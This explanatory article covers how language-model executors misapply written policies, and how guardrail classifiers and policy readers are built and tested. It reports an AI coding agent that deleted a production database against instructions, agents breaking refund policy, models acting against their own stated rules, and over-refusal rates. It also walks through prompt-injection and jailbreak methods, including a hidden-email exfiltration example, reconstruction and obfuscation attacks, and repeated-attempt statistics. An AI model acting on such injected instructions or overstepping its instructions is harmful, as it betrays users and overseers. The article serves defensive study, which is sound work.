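# Exploitable gaps between written policies and the neural models that enforce them

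## Policies, neural executors and the gap between them

A policy is a set of rules that defines which inputs, outputs or actions an organisation allows for its AI systems. For example, an airline may specify when its booking assistant can give refunds, and a social network may specify which posts its filters should remove. Organisations may write these policies in prose, logic or program code. The word "policy" also has related meanings. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) describes security engineers who use it to mean access controls, application developers who mean constraints on an agent's actions and outputs, and reinforcement learning specialists who mean the trained model itself.

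Increasingly, a language model applies the policy to each case. A language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A learned model that applies a policy is called a neural executor, and its decision on a case (allow or deny, safe or unsafe) is called a verdict. Sometimes the executor is the assistant itself, with the policy in its instructions. Often it is a guardrail classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs, outputs or actions. According to *LPG* (2026), a paper on making such classifiers faster, they are the dominant defence, and a newer kind, the policy-following guardrail, takes the policy text as input at run time. An executor can also be a safety judge, which reads the record of an agent's run afterwards and gives a verdict on whether the agent complied. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as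 a payment service.

### The gap, defined

An airline might have this rule: "A ticket may be refunded only if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer asks within 24 hours of booking." Strictly, "only if" doesn't promise a refund to everyone who meets a condition, but in this example the airline means it in the ordinary sense. It pays when at least one condition holds and refuses otherwise. A customer who books at noon on Monday and asks at 10 a.m. on Tuesday gets a refund, but one who waits until Friday to ask doesn't if the flight is still going ahead.

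Call the policy *P* and the case *x*, where *x* holds everything that bears on the verdict: the customer's message, the booking record, the payment that the assistant is about to make. The policy has an intended verdict *V*(*P*, *x*). The executor returns *J*(*P*, *x*), a notation close to the one that Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, use for safety judges. The translation gap is the set of cases on which the two differ:

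*G* = { *x* : *J*(*P*, *x*) ≠ *V*(*P*, *x*) }

The gap consists of cases that the executor wrongly allows and cases that it wrongly denies. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define a term for the absence of each kind of error. They model a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a function that returns "block" or "pass". A guard is sound if it blocks everything forbidden, permissive if it passes everything permitted, and exact if it does both. Either property alone is trivial to get, since a refund desk that refuses everybody is sound and one that pays everybody is permissive. The airline therefore learns little from a single accuracy figure until it knows whether the errors are refunds wrongly allowed or wrongly denied.

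*G* is harder to determine than the formula suggests, partly because nobody has a list of the intended verdicts. Amer and colleagues take the set of forbidden outputs as given and treat its specification as a separate question. In practice, people have to work out *V* from the policy's wording, and if the airline moves a flight by nine hours, they may disagree about whether it has "cancelled" the flight. Mathematical proofs about the network do not help much here, since they cover the vectors that encode sentences and not what the sentences mean (researchers call this the embedding gap). A model can also return different verdicts on the same prompt. Weng and colleagues measure this variation by running each prompt three times at the setting meant to remove randomness. For such an executor, each case has a probability of a wrong verdict, and a case can be in the gap on one run and outside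 it on the next.

### Three routes from rule to behaviour

The easiest way to make a model follow a rule is to put the written rule in its prompt. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because anyone can try to enforce any policy this way but nothing guarantees that the model will comply. Baracaldo gives the example of a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

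In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran an open-weight model of 26 billion parameters as an airline's customer-service agent in a simulation, with the airline's policy in its prompt. Of the 353 tool calls that changed stored data, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. The rate was 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause that requires the customer's confirmation. The model is fairly small, but stronger ones also struggle. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that supplies the policy in the prompt, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 54.2%, and scores generally fell once the rules contained exceptions and conditions. A model could easily make this kind of mistake with the refund rule. For example, if a flight leaves nine hours late and the customer asks for a refund four days after booking, the model might treat the long delay as a cancellation.

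Developers can instead train the rule into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. They reward answers that comply, or train the model to imitate examples of compliant answers. The model then doesn't need the policy text at run time. Suppose the airline trains a model on its past refund decisions, and in nearly every late refund that it granted, the customer's message contained the word "cancelled". The model may learn to respond to the word rather than to whether the airline cancelled the flight, and refund a customer who cancelled the trip themselves. The airline also has to train the model again whenever the rule changes, for example if it extends the window from 24 to 48 hours. With a policy-following guardrail, it only has to change the sentence in the policy. Baracaldo thinks that training narrows a model's security gap, but that no method so far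 is guaranteed to close it.

In policy-as-code, a deterministic engine gives the verdict instead of the model. Engineers write the rules in a machine-executable language and the engine applies them, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates written policies into the policy language Cedar (the "autoformalization" of the title), and an external engine then checks each of the agent's actions against the result.

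An engine of this sort enforces its rules even when they mistranslate the policy. When Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from a written policy, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. Two of the blocked tools were the ones that perform authentication, so no user could authenticate and every tool stayed blocked. An error in a coded refund rule could be harder to notice. If the program compares calendar dates and accepts a difference of one day, a customer who books at 12:30 a.m. on Monday can still claim a refund at 11:30 p.m. on Tuesday, 47 hours later.

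Even when the code is correct, the engine cannot evaluate "the airline cancelled the flight" until something, possibly a model again, supplies a yes or a no. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a language-model component fills in the arguments of formally verified policy code, because the agent's data may be unstructured. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026), a model similarly extracts facts from the user's query, without seeing the full policy, and a logic solver does the reasoning. If the refund system takes its facts from the customer's email, a customer who falsely writes that the airline cancelled the flight may get a refund even though the code contains no mistake.

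The refund rule is well suited to code because the cancellation and the number of hours are both recorded. Nair and colleagues contrast such objective criteria with ones that require judgement, such as whether a message is meant to cause harm. For those criteria, the model that extracts the facts has to make the judgement itself, so the translation gap arises in extracting the facts rather than in encoding the rule.

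### Errors and exploits

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot answer that departed from the airline's policy. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later explained that the airline did not permit this. The tribunal held the airline liable. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Either way, Moffatt had not tricked the chatbot, which gave a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

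An exploit can involve the same wrong verdict as an accidental error, but in an exploit somebody looked for the case or built it. A jailbreak is an input that the person talking to the model writes to make it act against its rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in data such as a web page, an email or an uploaded document, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. When a user asks an assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

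An error rate is an average over a set of cases, usually a test set or a sample of ordinary traffic, but an attacker can choose which cases to submit. Suppose an executor wrongly approves every refund request that mentions a connecting flight, and these make up 1% of ordinary requests. If it handles all other requests correctly, its error rate on ordinary traffic is 1%. A customer who notices the pattern can mention a connecting flight every time, which raises the error rate on that customer's requests to 100%.

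Amer and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on expected loss. Suppose an adversary is behind a share *a* of all uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability *s*, and causes a loss of at least *L* with each success. If no use produces a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least *a* × *s* × *L*, however small the average error on ordinary traffic. If one refund request in a thousand comes from a cheat, half of those requests succeed, and each success costs the airline a 400-dollar ticket, its expected loss is at least 20 cents per request, or 200,000 dollars over a million requests, even if its executor never errs on an honest customer. The average error rate does not give *s*, so someone has to measure it by attacking the system.

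### What repeated tries add up to

An attacker who has noticed no pattern in the executor's errors can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At an error rate of 1%, ten tries give a chance of under 10%, a hundred give about 63%, and 299 give 95%. An attacker can offset a lower error rate by making more tries. At 0.1%, a hundred tries give only about a 10% chance, but a thousand give about 63%.

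Real attempts are rarely independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, plots curves of this kind for rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. It labels them hypothetical because the chance of a success accumulates differently for near-duplicates, fresh variations and adaptive attacks.

Dependence often helps the defender, because failures cluster in the easier cases and a hundred tries at a hard one may achieve nothing. Suppose that 1% of cases fail on every try and the other 99% never do. The average error on a single try is 1%, and after a hundred tries at each case the attacker has still broken only 1% of them. The effect is less drastic when the chance of success varies more mildly between cases, but for a given average *p* the formula still overstates the share that the attacker breaks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in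 Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They derive that the share of unbroken cases shrinks as a power of *N*, which for large *N* is far slower than the exponential decline under independence.

Repeated attacks can succeed less often than they would if each try were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a benchmark on which strong injections broke that older model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independence would predict 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Anthropic's 2026 system card gives a clearer example, in which the security firm Gray Swan ran a trained attacker against Claude Sonnet 5, with the model's reasoning switched on, in 40 coding scenarios with 200 tries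 at each. About 0.3% of the tries succeeded. If each try had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have broken about 18 scenarios, but it broke seven. The results also depend on how the attacker varies the tries. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that repeated attempts on open-weight models were close to independent, while resending one identical prompt made the outcomes cluster and lowered the cumulative success rate, though only to 93.6% after ten attempts.

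Learning has the opposite effect. A person who has watched fifty attempts fail has a better idea of what to try next, so *p* rises during the search. An attacker can also learn beforehand. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Against the same Sonnet 5, successful tries rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, and broken scenarios from seven to 36. The executor's "error rate" under attack therefore depends on both the executor and the attacker, and the low figure partly reflected a weaker attacker. Successes were still clustered, since independent tries at a 19.47% success rate would have broken all 40 scenarios, and four remained unbroken.

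A single-try figure also doesn't reliably rank attacks. When Feng and colleagues compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. An organisation that tests each attack only once may therefore prepare for the one that is less effective over repeated tries.

Anthropic rightly describes its test as deliberately permissive. The attacker had optimised on the same scenarios used for scoring, whereas real attackers usually do not know the target deployment, and each extra attempt raises their chance of being detected. A cap on refund requests per customer would cut *N* directly, but it would do much less against a method that already works. Once the search has succeeded, the attacker can send the same injected email to a thousand inboxes, and every assistant that summarises it is exposed without further searching.

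## How guardrail classifiers get their rules

A guardrail classifier can stop an injected email before the assistant acts on it, but only if it has some version of the policy to apply. Developers mostly supply the policy in one of two ways. They can turn the written policy into labelled examples and train a classifier on them, which then classifies inputs without the policy text. Or they can use a policy-following guardrail, which interprets the policy text in each case.

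### Turning a constitution into examples

Anthropic trains classifiers on examples to keep its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method, which starts from a "constitution", a list of natural-language rules that sorts content into forbidden and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential because the classifier refuses too many harmless requests without them.

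A "helpful-only" language model, which has not been trained to refuse, then writes the training data, because an ordinary assistant would decline to write half of the examples. The model writes queries in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filters out any refusals. The developers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques. Finally, they add harmless queries from contractors to reduce false alarms.

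The model interprets the policy as it writes these examples. Suppose the airline built a refund classifier this way, and the generating model treated a nine-hour delay as a cancellation. Examples about long delays would carry the wrong label, and the classifier would learn the mistake. The airline could find this error by reading the examples. A situation that no category covers is harder to catch because it produces no examples, and the verdict then depends on how the network happens to generalise.

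Sharma and colleagues train one classifier for the user's input and another for the assistant's output. The output classifier works while the assistant is still writing, so that users can see the text as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer of *T* tokens with the label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

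*L* = λ · *L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | first *k* tokens)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *T*

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimated probability moves away from the label. The next-token term is the ordinary language-modelling loss, which the developers keep with weight λ to stabilise training. The sum covers every prefix of the answer, so the classifier has to predict from the first words how the answer will end. Later in training, the highest estimate so far gradually replaces the estimate at each token, because in deployment a single estimate above the threshold permanently stops the answer.

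### What attacks on the classifiers found

Anthropic had people attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. About 183 active participants could each earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the great majority of forbidden questions in a domain. They submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No reported attack got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have deployed it.

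The small increases in computation and refusals that Sharma and colleagues report are for a later version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and a constitution that covers only chemical weapons. In an automated test, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. When the developers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false-refusal rate was about 1.74%, so the rate depends on how much the policy forbids as well as on how good the classifier is.

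Most of the successful participants in the bounty programme had exploited the grading. A language model scored each answer against a checklist of technical details, and participants earned points with very long answers or by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent. The grader was also a neural model applying written rules, and its checklist didn't quite capture what the developers meant by a harmful answer. Some of the "successes" therefore exploited the gap between that checklist and the developers' intent, rather than a gap in the classifiers.

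The classifiers did worse in a public trial in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question together spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. They had an automated grader to show them when they were succeeding, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute announced what it believed to be the first fully automated attack to succeed against these classifiers. The attack used only information on whether the system had blocked an input.

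### Judging the whole exchange, cheaply

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) traces the earlier system's weaknesses to two classes of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble it. In output obfuscation, the model answers in substitute words or metaphors that look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the question. Both work because the earlier system used one classifier for the input and another that saw only the output. The policy forbids giving someone dangerous instructions, and whether a response does so can depend on the question.

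These attacks also make the model's answers worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This does little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question as the answer is being written. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, and most of the further work went into reducing that compute. The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that draws answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

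| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Added compute (earlier generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the cascade, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. Since the small classifier only escalates, it can be oversensitive without refusing any requests itself. The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion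 parameters, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion.

The probe has to score every token, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless sentences, and only one of them may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at token *t* in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ/τ), where *z*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that look harmless then add almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

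In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned language model. The final score for those exchanges was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. The combination beats either component alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports about 1% added compute and an 87% drop in refusals. The 87% compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Refusals fell by about a third compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the earlier generation, and both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the production version.

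The evidence on robustness is also weaker than 1,736 hours of red-teaming might suggest, because it rests on the discovery of a single high-risk vulnerability. At the earlier generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Bounty programmes can also miss vulnerabilities. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

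Developers can respond to a newly discovered attack by training another classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a classifier added to Claude Fable 5 blocks, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that led to US export controls on the model. That figure covers one known technique, and the block rate for the next one could be very different.

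### Supplying the policy at run time

The simplest way to avoid retraining is policy-as-prompt, in which a developer pastes the policy and the content into the prompt of a general-purpose language model and asks whether the content breaks the policy. Sharma and colleagues tried this before they turned to training, and later compared their trained classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one with instructions only, one that reasoned step by step and one with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. But the comparison used a single policy, for which the developers had already generated a large training set. An organisation with a new policy every month might reasonably choose prompting instead.

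OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models trained specifically to read policies. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone may download and modify them. Each model receives a policy and the content to classify, which can be a user's message, an assistant's answer or an entire chat. It writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion about where the content falls under the policy. The developer defines the categories and decides what to do with the result. A gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find fake reviews.

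The approach began as an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgement matched human experts'. This teaches the model to judge content against a policy, whereas a conventional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from what the "unsafe" examples have in common.

In the tests that OpenAI published alongside the models as *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The models OpenAI derived them from scored 32.5% and 32.1%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored 43.2%. Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%. The measure is strict because one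 wrong label makes the whole answer incorrect. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a score of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy.

The differences were small on two public test sets, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations that the model catches. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5, but they scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on ToxicChat, a collection of queries to an open-source chatbot.

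OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and compute. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all compute. To reduce this load in fields such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to select the relevant content and runs Safety Reasoner only on that. Safety Reasoner therefore never receives the violations that the fast classifiers miss. If the classifiers pass on 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner detects 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

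Developers can read the model's reasoning to see how it reached a verdict. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. Developers therefore have to check the reasoning against the policy, since a sensible-sounding explanation may apply a rule the policy doesn't contain.

The tuning may also have made the models easier to manipulate. When the models were tested as chat assistants, a use OpenAI advises against, the smaller one resisted 51.2% of attempts to override its system instructions through a user message, compared with 63.9% for the model it was tuned from. OpenAI doesn't know what caused the difference.

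### Executing an unfamiliar policy

A model can get many verdicts right while mostly ignoring the policy, because most policies forbid things it already learned to treat as harmful in training. *SafePyramid* tries to distinguish applying the policy from relying on that training. It contains 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots in ten domains, such as privacy and fraud, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model has to name every rule the conversation violates, about six on average.

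At level 0, a policy has about 16 rules that a model can check one by one. About half are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but don't apply to anything in it. Level 1 adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditional rules, which can tighten one, for about 29 rules in all. In one conversation about privacy, the chatbot's advice would comply with a basic rule, but a conditional rule requires written consent because the user describes the project as research and asks about including location data. Level 2 keeps the same structure but restates everything in a fictional framework with invented concepts and terms, so a model cannot rely on the usual safety categories.

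GPT-5.5's average of 54.2% comes from a fairly lenient score that gives partial credit. For a conversation that violates six rules, a model that misses one and wrongly adds another still gets half the credit. The table shows the stricter measure, the percentage of conversations for which a model named exactly the right set of rules.

| Model and setting | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
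| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

When the model judges one rule at a time, it also receives the parts of the policy relevant to that rule, already sorted. At level 1 this raised gpt-oss-safeguard from 2.0% to 42.3%, so its main difficulty with exceptions was evidently working out which rules affect which others. In a real deployment, somebody would have to do that sorting beforehand, and a policy of 33 rules would need 33 calls per conversation. The sorting did not help GPT-5.5 on the fictional policies, where the model first has to learn what the terms mean.

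At level 0, a common error was matching keywords without checking the context. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as statements the chatbot endorsed. At level 1, models often applied an exception because of a single suggestive phrase, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. A refund assistant with this weakness might pay a customer because they mention a cancelled hotel booking.

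More reasoning helps where the policies are complicated. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised GPT-5.5's lenient score by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2, but by very little at level 0. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work through a task in several steps, raised its average on a subset of the benchmark from 55.2% to 60.4%.

Errors in the benchmark's labels may explain some of the shortfall. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models decided by majority vote which rules each conversation violated. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled. But a correct answer counts as an exact match only when the whole answer key is right, and the labelling models probably made more mistakes on the policies that are hardest to apply. Still, label errors can hardly explain why gpt-oss-safeguard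 dropped to 2.0% at level 1 when GPT-5.5 got 35.3% with the same answer key.

An earlier benchmark, DynaBench, gives a more favourable impression of policy readers. It also supplies a policy with several rules, but requires only a yes-or-no judgement of whether the conversation breaks the policy. According to *SafePyramid*, many of DynaBench's rules are general instructions for the chatbot, such as thanking the customer at the end or never using emojis, so the task is closer to checking whether a model follows instructions. DynaBench has no separate tests for exceptions or unfamiliar frameworks. DynaGuard, the 8-billion-parameter classifier released with DynaBench, found the exact set of violated rules in 6.5% of *SafePyramid*'s level 0 conversations and in almost none at the higher levels, even when it judged one rule at a time.

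### Speed against policy reasoning

Two experiments in *LPG* help to explain such results. In one, the researchers took content that violated a policy and deleted only the rule or rules it broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard did so in only 36%, and otherwise still called the content unsafe although no remaining rule forbade it. The researchers conclude that specialised training had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies.

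The other experiment changed only the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B kept its average accuracy, but about one in nine of its verdicts changed with the order.

Reasoning thus makes a verdict depend more on the rules, but it is slow, and a classifier that screens live traffic has little time. Latent Policy Guardrail, the system that gives *LPG* its name, tries to keep the reasoning and drop most of the words. A larger "teacher" model first writes explanations in three stages: what the user is after, which rules are relevant, and the verdict with the numbers of the violated rules. A smaller model then learns to carry out the first two stages without text. Normally, a language model turns its internal state into a word and feeds the word back in as the next input. Here a learned projection feeds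 the internal state back in directly:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *e*ₜ₊₁ the next input. The researchers call each such step a latent token. During training, the model has to be able to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from its latent tokens, and its state just before the verdict has to resemble the state of a model that has written its reasoning out. Without that second requirement, accuracy drops by nearly 20 points. The researchers also vary the policy list from example to example, so that the model cannot simply memorise the rules or their order.

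With ten latent tokens, the 4-billion-parameter version reached 84.5% accuracy and an F1 score of 77.9% on benchmarks similar to its training data. It ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, and came close to the accuracy of full written reasoning with about a fifth of the delay. Using more than 20 latent tokens brought little further improvement.

Guardrail classifiers gain speed by leaving out the explanation. The output is a short string, such as "unsafe" followed by a rule number, so an auditor can see which rule the model applied but not how it interpreted that rule. If the model cited the airline's cancellation clause, the output wouldn't show whether it had treated a long delay as a cancellation.

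### Policies that exist only in the weights

A model can also judge content with almost no policy text, relying on what it learned in training. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method at Anthropic. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the computations for the conversation are still in memory.

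Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% therefore measures how far two neural models agree, and it wouldn't detect cases where both misread the usage policy in the same way.

When a model's rules are in its weights, an organisation might hope to learn them by asking the model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how far such answers can be trusted. Four models answered five questions about their own policies in each of 45 categories of harm, including when they would refuse, when they would comply and whether a fictional or professional setting would change their response. A judge model sorted the answers into types. Under an "absolute" rule, the model refuses every request. A "conditional" rule names circumstances in which the model will help,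 and an "adaptive" rule also depends on how the user frames the request. If the answer was too vague to test, the rule counted as "opaque". Mittal then sent the models benchmark prompts in fresh conversations and calculated how often their behaviour matched the stated rule.

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini behaved as it said it would 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 55%, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Llama-3.3-70B 25%. The two lowest-scoring models also claimed most often that they would always refuse, in over 70% of categories. On religious proselytising, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 said that it would always refuse but complied every time. The score for o4-mini excludes the 29% of categories in which its rule was opaque, meaning that the model could not or would not state it. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

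Several features of the audit probably exaggerate the mismatch. Most of the harmful prompts were linguistic variations of 450 originals, and models refused the variations much less often than the originals, so the scores partly measure sensitivity to wording. The audit used a list of 48 phrases to detect refusals, so a substantial reply that declined in other words would count as compliance. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also one of the four models under test, although Mittal describes it as external to them. The models are now old, and newer ones may describe their own rules more accurately. But even if the true mismatch is half as large, an organisation couldn't use a model's account of its own rules as documentation of what it will do.

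### Fixed readings and fresh ones

A trained classifier applies the same interpretation of the policy until someone retrains it, which helps with testing. Developers can search the training examples for misinterpretations before deployment, and red-teamers can spend weeks attacking the same classifier that customers will use. However, any flaw attackers find also stays exploitable until the next round of training.

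With a policy reader, the airline depends on the model to find the relevant clauses and resolve the exceptions correctly on every call, including the first calls after the airline edits the policy. Good results under the old policy are only weak evidence that the model will apply the new one correctly, particularly if the edit adds an exception. If the assistant handles a million requests a year, the model has to interpret the refund rule a million times, and it can misread the rule any of those times.

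## When the policy is reworded

An organisation can edit a policy without changing its rules. A lawyer at the airline might change a sentence from passive to active, replace "must not" with "is prohibited from", or move all the exceptions to the top of the page. If the conditions for a refund stay the same, the verdicts should too. Weng and colleagues call this policy invariance and tested it on safety judges. Developers use these judges to compare agents and decide which to deploy, and often treat the verdicts as facts about what the agents did.

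Researchers already knew that rewording a prompt can change a language model's answer, but in most of their experiments the correct answer stays the same whatever the prompt says. A policy defines the correct verdict, so a test has to check both that verdicts stay the same when only the wording changes and that they change when the rule does. The second check is needed because a judge that ignored the policy would pass the first.

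### Three requirements

The first of the three principles in the test is that a meaning-preserving rewrite should change verdicts no more often than running the identical prompt again. For a rewrite *T*, the excess flip rate is

Δ(*T*) = *P*(verdict changes under *T*) − *P*(jitter)

Jitter is how often the judge's verdict changes when the prompt stays the same, measured as the share of pairs with different verdicts among its three runs of the original prompt. If 8% of verdicts change after a rewrite and jitter is 5%, the excess flip rate is 3%.

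The second principle covers real changes to the rules. The researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of misconduct. Under the strict policy, sharing user data with a third party is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, it is unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one should change some verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and hardly any from "safe" to "unsafe". The directional ratio is the share of changed verdicts that move in the expected direction.

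According to the third principle, any remaining instability should fall on cases that people also find hard. ASSEBench, a collection of agent records, gives each record two human labels, one by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard. A record counts as clear if the labels agree and as ambiguous if they differ. When a meaning-preserving rewrite changes the verdict on a clear record, Weng and colleagues call the flip unreasonable. (A rule can also be ambiguous in itself, which is a separate problem.)

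### Rewriting without changing the meaning

Under the experiment's base policy, the judge must answer "unsafe" if the agent does any of six things, such as facilitating fraud or taking a consequential action that the user did not verify. A language model that was not among the judges rewrote this policy in three ways that should preserve its meaning. It changed the syntax (for example, from active to passive), substituted equally strong synonyms, and moved exceptions from the middle of a clause to the front.

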